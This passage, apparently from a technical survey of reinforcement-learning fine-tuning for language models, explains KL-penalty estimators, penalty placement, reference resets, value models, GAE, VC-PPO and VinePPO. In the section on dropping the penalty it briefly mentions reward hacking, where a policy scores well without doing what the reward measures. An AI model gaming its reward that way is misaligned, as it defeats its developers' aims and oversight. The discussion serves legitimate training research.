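Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They reason that maximising reward without the divergence term leads to collapse, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. But the Bayesian view and the penalised objective have the same optimum, so adopting the Bayesian view does not change the target policy for PPO. They also concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing $\beta$. The account also does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in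 experiments at Anthropic.

### Estimating the divergence

Training software estimates the divergence from rollouts. For each sampled token it takes the ratio $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators:

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

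Suppose the policy in the example has reached the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$, where the true divergence is 0.45. The ratio $u$ is 2.92 for the wrong answer and 0.39 for either right one, so a single draw gives these estimates:

| Estimator | If the wrong answer is drawn | If a right answer is drawn | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −1.07 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| $k_2$ | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
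| $k_3$ | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The estimator $k_1$ is correct on average, but single estimates are noisy and can be negative, although a KL divergence never is. $k_2$ has little noise but is slightly biased. $k_3$ adds $u - 1$ to $k_1$. This term has mean zero, so it keeps the estimate correct on average, and it offsets much of the noise.

The benefit of $k_3$ depends on how far apart the policies are. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At 0.5, the ratios were 2 for $k_1$ and 1.7 for $k_3$, and the average of $k_2$ was off by 25%.

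Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise in another way. At each position in a sampled response, their estimator uses the policy's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just for the sampled token. When they trained models to write text with a chosen sentiment, this made training steadier, and the resulting models more often achieved the best available trade-off between reward and divergence.

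### In the reward or in the loss

PPO usually puts the KL penalty in the reward. Each token receives a reward of $-\beta k_1$, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. PPO treats these rewards as constants when it computes advantages, so a token's advantage also reflects the policy's drift from the reference on later tokens. GRPO instead adds $\beta k_3$ for each token to the loss and differentiates that term directly.

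The choice matters because the average of any estimate $\hat{k}$ depends on the policy in two ways. A change in the parameters alters the estimate for each response, and it also alters how often the policy writes that response. The full gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla \hat{k}] + \mathbb{E}[\hat{k}\, \nabla \log \pi].$$

The gradient of the expected KL estimate is the sum of two terms. The first comes from differentiating the estimate itself, and the second comes from the policy's effect on which responses are sampled. Putting the penalty in the loss supplies only the first term, and putting it in the reward supplies only the second. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that an estimator can therefore be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient.

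For $k_1$, the first term is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged on average. The second term is therefore the whole gradient, so $k_1$ belongs in the reward. In the loss, it only adds noise to the gradient and does not keep the policy close to the reference, however large $\beta$ is.

With $k_3$ in the loss, the average gradient equals the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence with the two policies swapped. This penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference, but the optimum is different, and Tang and Munos give a formula for it. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.47 and 0.24, close to the intended 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. At $\beta = 0.1$ the gap is wider, and the wrong answer keeps a probability of 6.8% instead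 of the intended 0.01%.

Putting $k_3$ in the reward can push the policy further from the reference. In the example, the policy has cut the wrong answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.24, so a penalty for drift should push it back up. $k_1$ does this, because subtracting −1.07 raises the reward. With $k_3$, the wrong answer incurs a penalty of 0.85 and the right answers only 0.32, so training makes the wrong answer even less likely.

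The slightly biased $k_2$ has the correct gradient in the loss, at least for a single token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore reports the value of $k_3$ but trains with the gradient of $k_2$. Tang and Munos caution that any token-by-token loss is still incomplete, because it ignores how a token affects the divergence later in the response.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the combinations of $k_1$ and $k_3$. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1 and fresh rollouts at every step:

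| Combination | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best accuracy |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | That of the swapped divergence, token by token | Stable, with lower accuracy |

On mathematics tests at $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6% higher, in relative terms, with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss. It was 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training did not cover. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). The correct gradient helped both models, but these results don't show that it helps mainly with unfamiliar subjects.

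Tang and Munos found a smaller difference in ordinary training. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at $\beta = 0.001$, $k_3$ in the loss achieved about the same reward for a given divergence as the correct gradient. They suggest that the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal while the policy stays close to the reference. The difference became clear when they trained a model of the same size to match a 70-billion-parameter model, because the two were far apart at the start. In that experiment, $k_3$ in the loss made little progress. One team measured training reward and the other measured test accuracy, but neither found an advantage for $k_3$ in the loss.

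*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's version also omits a factor needed when the rollouts come from an older policy. The $k_3$ term should be multiplied by the probability ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy. Differentiating this ratio also supplies the missing half of the gradient for each token. The paper's full method beat DAPO by up to 6 points on AIME, but it also changed the clipping rule and updated the reference periodically, so the gain can't be credited to the corrected penalty alone.

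### Adapting β and resetting the reference

The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Only the quotient $R/\beta$ appears in the formula for the optimum, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues avoided choosing a fixed value in some of their runs on GPT-2. They chose a target for the divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{measured KL} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big).$$

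If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 11, $e$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. The clip limits each change to 2%, so $\beta$ takes at least 35 batches to double. The original PPO paper also tested an adaptive $\beta$, but its penalty measured divergence from the sampling policy.

In long runs, even a well-chosen $\beta$ eventually stops progress. At $\beta = 0.5$ in the three-answer example, raising the average reward above 0.76 increases the KL penalty by more than it increases the reward. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), reports that training against verifiers typically stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty comes to dominate the objective. To avoid this, ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training, periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same method and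 also clears the optimiser's running averages at each reset.

A reset lets the policy take another step of the same size. If training in the example reaches its optimum and the reference then moves to that optimum, the next optimum has probabilities of 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32, and the average reward rises to 0.96. A third round raises it to 0.99. The right answers keep their 2:1 ratio.

In theory, $i$ rounds at a fixed $\beta$ lead to the same optimum as a single round at $\beta/i$ with the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether lowering $\beta$ on that schedule works as well as resetting. Lowering $\beta$ clearly beat keeping it fixed, but resetting did better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the responses that worked in the previous round, whereas a weaker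 pull towards the original model does not.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) supports resets with a proof about coverage, roughly the probability the policy keeps on the best responses the base model could already write. A penalty tied to the base model must be weak for the policy to improve much, but a weak penalty does not prevent coverage from collapsing. With resets, simplified versions of PPO and GRPO both preserve coverage and reach the optimum if each round is solved accurately enough.

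However, resetting the reference policy removes the limit on total drift from the SFT model. After $i$ rounds, the optimal policy weights each response by $e^{iR/\beta}$, so any error in the reward model is multiplied by $i$ in the exponent.

### The case for dropping the penalty

*DAPO* removes the penalty, arguing that a policy has to move far from the initial model to learn long reasoning, so restricting drift is unnecessary. It also relies on a rule-based verifier because reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Yuan and colleagues also dropped the penalty in VC-PPO, arguing that a verifier is harder to game. Without the penalty, the reference network no longer has to be run. Lambert notes that many systems for training reasoning now turn the penalty off entirely.

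The argument about distance may be weak, because the closed-form optimum suggests that accuracy alone requires little drift from the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the nearest policy that always solves it has a KL divergence from the reference of only $-\log p$. For a problem solved once in a thousand attempts, this is 6.9, which gives a penalty of 0.007 units of reward at $\beta = 0.001$.

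A change in the way the model writes incurs a much larger penalty, because divergence adds up over tokens. Suppose the policy differs from the reference by an average of 0.05 per token over a response of 10,000 tokens. The total divergence is 500, so at the same $\beta$ the penalty is 0.5, half the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer when the verifier gives 1 or 0. DAPO's argument therefore makes most sense when training has to turn short answers into long reasoning. The paper adds its other changes one at a time but never tests removing the penalty separately, so its experiments don't show whether the removal helps.

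Some evidence from training with reward models also counts against the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. For the same divergence, the penalty allowed a higher reward-model score but did not improve the quality it was meant to measure. Shah and colleagues' tests with a verifier also count against the penalty, since a smaller $\beta$ gave higher accuracy with either of the two stable combinations when rollouts were fresh.

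### Drift and forgetting without the penalty

If a verifier gives every right answer the same reward and there is no KL penalty, many policies are equally good. In the three-answer example, any split between A and B earns an average reward of 1, but some splits move the model further from the reference than others. Keeping the reference's 2:1 ratio of A to B gives a KL divergence of 1.20, while putting all the probability on B gives 2.30.

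Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends towards the nearest of these policies even without a penalty. The policy learns from responses that it already writes, so training shifts probability among them. SFT instead pulls the policy towards the example responses, so if every example gave answer B, the policy would move towards the more distant solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the nearest perfect policy. Their proof assumes a convex family of policies, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition.

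Their experiments test whether the nearer solution also preserves more of a model's earlier abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, either with SFT or with GRPO without a KL penalty. They ran each method dozens of times with different settings and tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Scores on these benchmarks stayed almost unchanged with GRPO as the model improved at the new task, but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

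Forgetting correlated with the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In an image-classification experiment small enough for the researchers to train to convergence many times, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

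Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends on the final policy rather than the algorithm used to reach it. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, they also tested a version of reinforcement learning that used only correct responses. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, so the advantage came from training on the model's own responses and did not depend on penalising wrong answers.

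These results weaken one reason for the KL penalty, since training against a verifier can stay close to the starting model without it. But they cover models of moderate size, don't establish why drift on one task damages performance on others, and leave out training on rollouts from older policies, which is common in large systems. Training against a reward model is also a different case. InstructGPT used a KL penalty and still needed an added pretraining loss to recover lost abilities.

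### The case for keeping it

*Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty because it helps maintain entropy, stabilizes training and discourages the policy from fitting spurious reward signals. The disagreement with DAPO is partly due to their different starting models. DAPO began with a pretrained model that had to learn long reasoning during the run, while ProRL began with one that already wrote coherent reasoning, so its policy had less need to move far from the reference.

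The penalty also helps when a system generates text while updating the policy, which makes the rollouts out of date. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on Countdown, a number puzzle, at three levels of delay. Some runs without a penalty were unstable, and a penalty with a $\beta$ of only 0.005 stabilized them, whether it used $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. A similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics gave the same pattern.

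A more selective penalty could avoid part of the conflict between learning and staying close to the reference policy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes CoKL, which compares the two policies only on correct responses. In the three-answer example, the reference policy divides its correct responses 2:1 between A and B. CoKL is zero for any policy that keeps this ratio, however rare the wrong answer becomes, so it doesn't limit accuracy. If the policy moved to 95% A and 5% B, CoKL would rise to 0.40, although the verifier would still give both answers full reward. The method needs a verifier to identify correct responses, and it can preserve solutions only for problems that the reference policy sometimes solves.

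## The value model, and why PPO failed on long responses

The advantages determine which tokens PPO makes more likely, within the limits set by clipping and the KL penalty. PPO computes them from the value model's predictions, which on long reasoning can be inaccurate enough to ruin the policy. When Yuan and colleagues applied ordinary PPO to Qwen2.5-32B, the model's accuracy on AIME problems fell as soon as training began, and its responses became much shorter.

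### What the value model learns

The value model is usually a copy of a language model with a new output layer. This layer produces one number, the predicted final reward, instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The network processes the prompt and response in one pass and predicts the reward at every position, using only the text up to that point.

Training minimises the squared error between the predictions and a target:

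$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{V}_t)^2\big].$$

$\phi$ is the value model's parameters, $V_\phi(s_t)$ is its prediction and $\hat{V}_t$ is the target. The simplest target is the reward the response finally received. Suppose 30% of the continuations from some state receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. A prediction of $v$ then has an average loss of $0.3(1-v)^2 + 0.7v^2$, which is smallest at $v = 0.3$. Minimizing squared error therefore moves the prediction towards the average reward, which is the value of the state.

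Even at $v = 0.3$ the loss is 0.21, because single outcomes still vary. Developers therefore often monitor explained variance instead:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{V}_t - V_\phi(s_t))}{\text{Var}(\hat{V}_t)}.$$

A value of 1 means the predictions fit the targets perfectly. Predicting the same number everywhere gives 0, and a negative value means the predictions are worse than a constant.

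Many implementations also clip the value loss. They compute the squared error for the new prediction and for the same prediction clipped to within 0.2 of the old one, then use the larger error. If the target is 1 and the prediction has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, the clipped prediction is 0.5, and the two errors are 0.16 and 0.25. The loss is 0.25, and its gradient is zero because the clipped prediction stays at 0.5 when the parameters change slightly.

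### Generalised advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed the method that PPO uses to turn predictions into advantages. It starts from the change in predicted reward that each token brings:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, and the prediction after the last token counts as zero. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the current change and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ at each step:

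$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The full formula also contains a discount factor, which is 1 here. At $\lambda = 0$, only the token's own change counts, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the value model. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, the final reward minus the current prediction. Any $\lambda$ below 1 involves bootstrapping, which means using the value model's predictions in place of part of the observed reward.

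Take a response of five tokens that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value model is accurate except after the second token, where it predicts 0.4 although the true value is 0.7. The last three columns show each token's advantage if the last token makes the answer right, followed by its advantage if the last token makes it wrong:

| Token | Predicted value before it | True value before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
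|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.43 / −0.39 | 0.50 / −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.20 / −0.20 | 0.35 / −0.51 | 0.40 / −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.58 / −0.33 | 0.60 / −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / −0.66 | 0.30 / −0.70 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 / −0.80 | 0.20 / −0.80 | 0.20 / −0.80 |

The calculation runs backwards from the end. For a right answer at $\lambda = 0.95$, the fourth token gets 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.29, and the third gets 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.29 = 0.58.

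The second token raised the true chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7, so its true advantage is +0.10. At $\lambda = 0$, its estimated advantage is always −0.20, a bias that more rollouts do not correct. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is +0.40 or −0.60, depending on later tokens. Since 70% of continuations succeed, the average is the correct +0.10, but single estimates are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.46. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the average is 0.085 if all other predictions are right, so one wrong prediction does little harm.

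In tests on simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99. A walking robot receives a reward for its forward speed at every step, a hundred times per simulated second, so an estimate that covers only the next few dozen steps still includes plenty of reward. Developers kept the default of 0.95 from robotics and video games when they trained language models, even though a language model receives no reward until its last token.

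### Two faults in ordinary PPO

Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse in response length to how the value model was initialised. They ruled out the verifier as the cause because it checks only the final answer and does not favour short responses. The bias toward shorter responses therefore had to come from the advantages. When they plotted advantages against token position, they found that advantages were more inflated for earlier tokens.

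Developers commonly start the value model as a copy of the reward model, as Huang and colleagues did for summarisation. A reward model learns to score only finished responses, and it tends to give unfinished ones lower scores the more text they are missing. Used as a value model, it therefore predicts a higher reward as the response gets longer, even when the chance of a right answer has not changed, and each rise counts as an advantage.

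Suppose the predictions rise by 0.01 per token for no good reason and are right on average at the end. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage of a token far from the end is overestimated by 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.20. Ten steps before the end, the overestimate is only about 0.08, because fewer rises follow. With a steady rise, the bias would be nearly constant except in the last hundred or so tokens. For the bias to keep changing across thousands of tokens, the predictions would have to rise fastest near the start.

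Yuan and colleagues say that this bias makes the policy favour early tokens and so write shorter responses. An error that is the same for every possible next token acts as a baseline and cancels out of the policy gradient on average, so a bias that depends only on position cannot shorten responses. But text looks more complete after a token that starts to conclude the answer than after one that opens another line of reasoning. If the copied reward model scores the more complete text higher, the concluding token gets the larger advantage even when more reasoning would help.

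The second fault is that the reward barely reaches early tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward reaches a token 100 steps earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. At 1,000 steps the weight is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. This affects the value model as well as the policy, because ordinary PPO uses the same $\lambda$ to build the value target:

$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_\phi(s_t).$$

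For an early token in a long response, this target consists almost entirely of the value model's own predictions for later tokens, which lie about 20 tokens ahead on average. If each prediction were updated only towards its own target, information about the reward would move back roughly 20 tokens per round of training and would need about 400 rounds to cross a response of 8,000 tokens. A neural network can learn faster than this by generalising between positions, but training it on its own changing predictions tends to be unstable.

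### Value pretraining and decoupled GAE

Yuan and colleagues call their repaired algorithm Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). It makes two changes.

Value pretraining corrects the value model's starting point. A fixed policy, usually the SFT model, continuously generates responses, and the value model learns to predict their final rewards, with $\lambda = 1$, until its loss and explained variance settle. The developers then save this value model and load it at the start of every later run. During pretraining, the loss fell quickly and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the predictions moving into the right range, and the slow phase as the value model learning which tokens help. After pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

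Decoupled GAE uses a different $\lambda$ for the value target than for the policy's advantages. The value target uses $\lambda = 1$, so every token's target is the full final reward. The policy keeps a lower $\lambda$, such as 0.95, to limit noise. Yuan and colleagues argue that the value model can tolerate noisy targets because minimizing squared error averages out the noise, whereas noisy advantages harm the policy directly.

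Schulman and colleagues had already made this separation in 2015, when they trained their value model on full returns and used a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. They also tried a bootstrapped value target and noticed no difference, but their robots earned rewards throughout each episode.

### Whether a separate λ adds bias

Yuan and colleagues offer a proof that the policy can use a value model trained with any $\lambda$ without additional bias. They rewrite GAE as a weighted average of estimated rewards, minus the prediction at the current state. If $n$ tokens remain, including the current one, this is

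$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lambda^{k-1}\, V_\phi(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{n-1} R - V_\phi(s_t).$$

The last term is a baseline that does not depend on the token chosen at $s_t$, so on average it contributes nothing to the policy gradient. They therefore conclude that even an arbitrary value function adds no bias.

The conclusion does not follow when $\lambda$ is below 1, because the predictions inside the sum come after the chosen token and depend on it. If $\varepsilon(s)$ is the error of the prediction at state $s$, the bias that remains is

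$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lambda^{k-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(s_{t+k}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is zero. Below 1, it generally disappears from the policy gradient only if the predictions are right or their errors don't depend on which token the policy chooses. In the five-token example, an error of −0.3 at one position shifts the second token's advantage by 0.05 × −0.3 = −0.015. If the same error persisted over the next 100 tokens, the shift would be about −0.30, which would turn a true advantage of +0.10 into −0.20.

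Schulman and colleagues stated in 2015 that a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves an upper bound on GAE's total bias. The bound approaches twice the value function's largest prediction error as the discount factor approaches 1, but half of it comes from the baseline term, which does not bias the policy gradient.

It is still true that using $\lambda = 1$ for the value target adds no bias of its own and removes a source of error from the predictions the policy relies on. Qi and colleagues tested this change on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising the value target's $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1 and keeping the policy's at 0.99. The reward became steadier and rose faster. With the bootstrapped target, explained variance had quickly approached 1 because the target contained the value model's own earlier predictions and was therefore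 easy to fit, but training had remained unstable.

### The results on Qwen2.5-32B

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples to teach it the response format. They then trained it mostly on mathematics, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In the table, pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@32 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts. GPQA contains science questions and Codeforces contains programming problems. These runs allowed a context of 8,000 tokens:

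| Test | PPO | GRPO | VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | VC-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME pass@1 | 5.6 | 35.8 | 29.4 | 41.9 |
| AIME pass@32 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 76.6 |
| GPQA | 38.7 | – | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| Codeforces | 7.3 | – | 9.9 | 11.4 |

With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9. The often-quoted rise from 5.6 to 49.0 reflects both the repairs and a doubled context length. Without the longer context, the repairs raised the score from 5.6 to 41.9. VC-PPO clearly led GRPO only on AIME. On GPQA, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 49.4, and on Codeforces, VC-PPO scored 12.8 and GRPO 12.6.

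A second set of runs kept the value target at $\lambda = 1$ and varied the policy's $\lambda$:

| Test | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME pass@1 | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME pass@32 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

The scores at $\lambda = 1.0$ match those of VC-PPO without decoupled GAE on three of the four measures, probably because the run without decoupling used $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the value target. If so, the run shows that bootstrapping helped the policy, but it does not test ordinary PPO's shared setting of $\lambda = 0.95$. It therefore does not show that a value target at 0.95 causes failure once the value model has been pretrained.

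At a policy $\lambda$ of 1, PPO with a pretrained value model scored 29.4 on AIME, below GRPO's 35.8. The value model gave PPO an advantage over GRPO only when the policy bootstrapped from it. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the final reward has almost no direct weight 1,000 tokens earlier, so most of the useful signal early in a response had to come from the value model's predictions.

Yuan and colleagues describe both repairs as essential, but they report no run that used decoupled GAE without value pretraining. *VAPO*, from the same laboratory, reports such a run in a larger system, and the AIME score never rose above about 11. Removing decoupled GAE from the full system lowered the score by 27 points.

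The amount of pretraining also mattered. Yuan and colleagues pretrained value models for 50, 100 or 150 steps and compared the policies after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. AIME pass@1 was 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1, respectively. They suggest that the longest pretraining caused overfitting, but the other scores barely changed between 100 and 150 steps: pass@32 went from 63.3 to 63.6, GPQA from 48.5 to 48.4 and Codeforces from 8.6 to 8.9. The evidence against 150 steps is therefore a single score, and they report only one result for each setting.

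### PPO with λ = 1 throughout

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reached nearly the same AIME score without either repair. They trained Qwen2.5-32B using PPO with $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the value target. They initialized the value model from the base model with a random output layer and did not pretrain it. The trained model averaged 48.1 on AIME 2024 over 16 attempts. DeepSeek scored 47.0 with the same base model and ten times as many training steps.

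In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the training reward at $\lambda = 1$ rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar pattern on MATH, a set of competition problems, where PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$.

These results support Yuan and colleagues' finding that ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ works badly on reasoning, but they also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to set $\lambda = 1$. The advantage is then $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, so the value prediction is only a baseline and its errors cannot bias the policy gradient. Starting from a base model also avoids the reward model's tendency to score unfinished text too low.

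A bad baseline still adds noise, so pretraining can help even at $\lambda = 1$. *T1* (2026), which trains language models on long tasks in a computer terminal, reports that explained variance began at −33.6 without a warm-up. At $\lambda = 1$, this means the variance of the advantages was about 35 times what it would have been with a constant baseline. With the warm-up, explained variance never went negative and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

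Researchers disagree about whether the policy should bootstrap at all. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, $\lambda = 1$ was the worst of four settings, while Hu and colleagues found it better than 0.95. Batch size may account for part of the difference. Hu and colleagues used 128 prompts with 64 responses each, or 8,192 rollouts per update. Wei and colleagues explain that a larger batch reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged, so it removes much of the noise from $\lambda = 1$ but none of the bias from a lower setting. Yuan and colleagues do not report their batch size, so this explanation remains untested.

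Hu and colleagues also updated the policy only once per batch, but took 12 gradient steps on the value model with the same data. This gave the value model more chance to keep up with the policy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the earlier instability to how developers updated the policy, not to the value network, and reports that the instability lessens when each update is small and has little noise.

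Training with $\lambda = 1$ is not always stable, though. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports stable PPO training on eight problems with $\lambda$ below 1, but unstable training on four problems with $\lambda = 1$. In one of the unstable runs, the returns grew exponentially from about step 100. The runs used different problems as well as different settings, so they don't isolate the effect of $\lambda$.

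The best $\lambda$ may also lie between the values that these teams tried. *Le Critique* compared $\lambda = 1$ with 0.999888, at which the first token of an 8,192-token response still receives 40% of the final reward signal. The lower value earned clearly higher rewards. A search that tries 0.99 and then 1 misses this range. The best value depends on response length, so VAPO later adjusted the policy's $\lambda$ for each response based on its length.

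### How well value models rank partial solutions

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a value model can distinguish a promising partial solution from a poor one. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school word problems (GSM8K), with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy continue it 256 times and counted how many continuations were correct.

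For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, the value model's predictions were poor. It often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never succeeded, and low values to good ones. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose during training but reached only 65%. When five possible next steps were sampled from the same point, the value model gave its highest prediction to the best one little more often than chance (20%) for most of the training.

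Its explained variance was nevertheless between 0.7 and 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues describe as a sign of a well-trained value model. Both results can hold because explained variance pools partial solutions to different problems. If 80% of the variation in true values comes from some problems being easier than others, a value model that captures only a problem's difficulty can have an explained variance of 0.8. It would still rank the possible next steps within a problem at random, and a token's advantage is supposed to measure the differences between those steps.

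The value model's errors were also larger towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the model can rely on memorization for early steps because they resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied. If this pattern continues over thousands of tokens, the problem should be worse for long reasoning.

VinePPO replaces the value model with extra sampling. It divides a response into reasoning steps, generates nine new continuations from the start of each step, and uses their average reward as the value at that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, which is the $\lambda = 0$ formula. With a trained value model, this choice of $\lambda$ gives the most bias, but VinePPO avoids that bias because its sampled values are correct on average.

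VinePPO achieved higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets. The PPO baseline used $\lambda = 1$, which had worked best in a search between 0.95 and 1, so bootstrapping bias can't explain its lower accuracy. The remaining difference is that VinePPO scores each step by how much it changes the chance of success, whereas PPO at $\lambda = 1$ gives a good step a negative advantage whenever a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

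The extra sampling raised the time per training step from 80 to 380 seconds for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 312 to 583 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third of the time PPO took for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger one, because it needed far fewer steps. It also saved the memory that a value model and its optimiser require.

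This approach takes much more compute on longer responses, because they have more steps to sample from and each continuation is longer. For a 500-token response with ten steps, nine continuations per step add about 45 times as many tokens as the response itself. For a 10,000-token response with steps of the same size, they add about 900 times the response's length. A value model avoids this extra sampling by predicting every token's value in a single pass.

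## DAPO: comparing responses in place of a value model

VinePPO replaces the value model by sampling new continuations from the middle of a response. DAPO adopts GRPO's method of comparing several complete responses to the same prompt, which takes less compute.

### GRPO's group baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) drops the value model because of its cost, and because it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. GRPO instead samples $G$ responses to each question, scores them, and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

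$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

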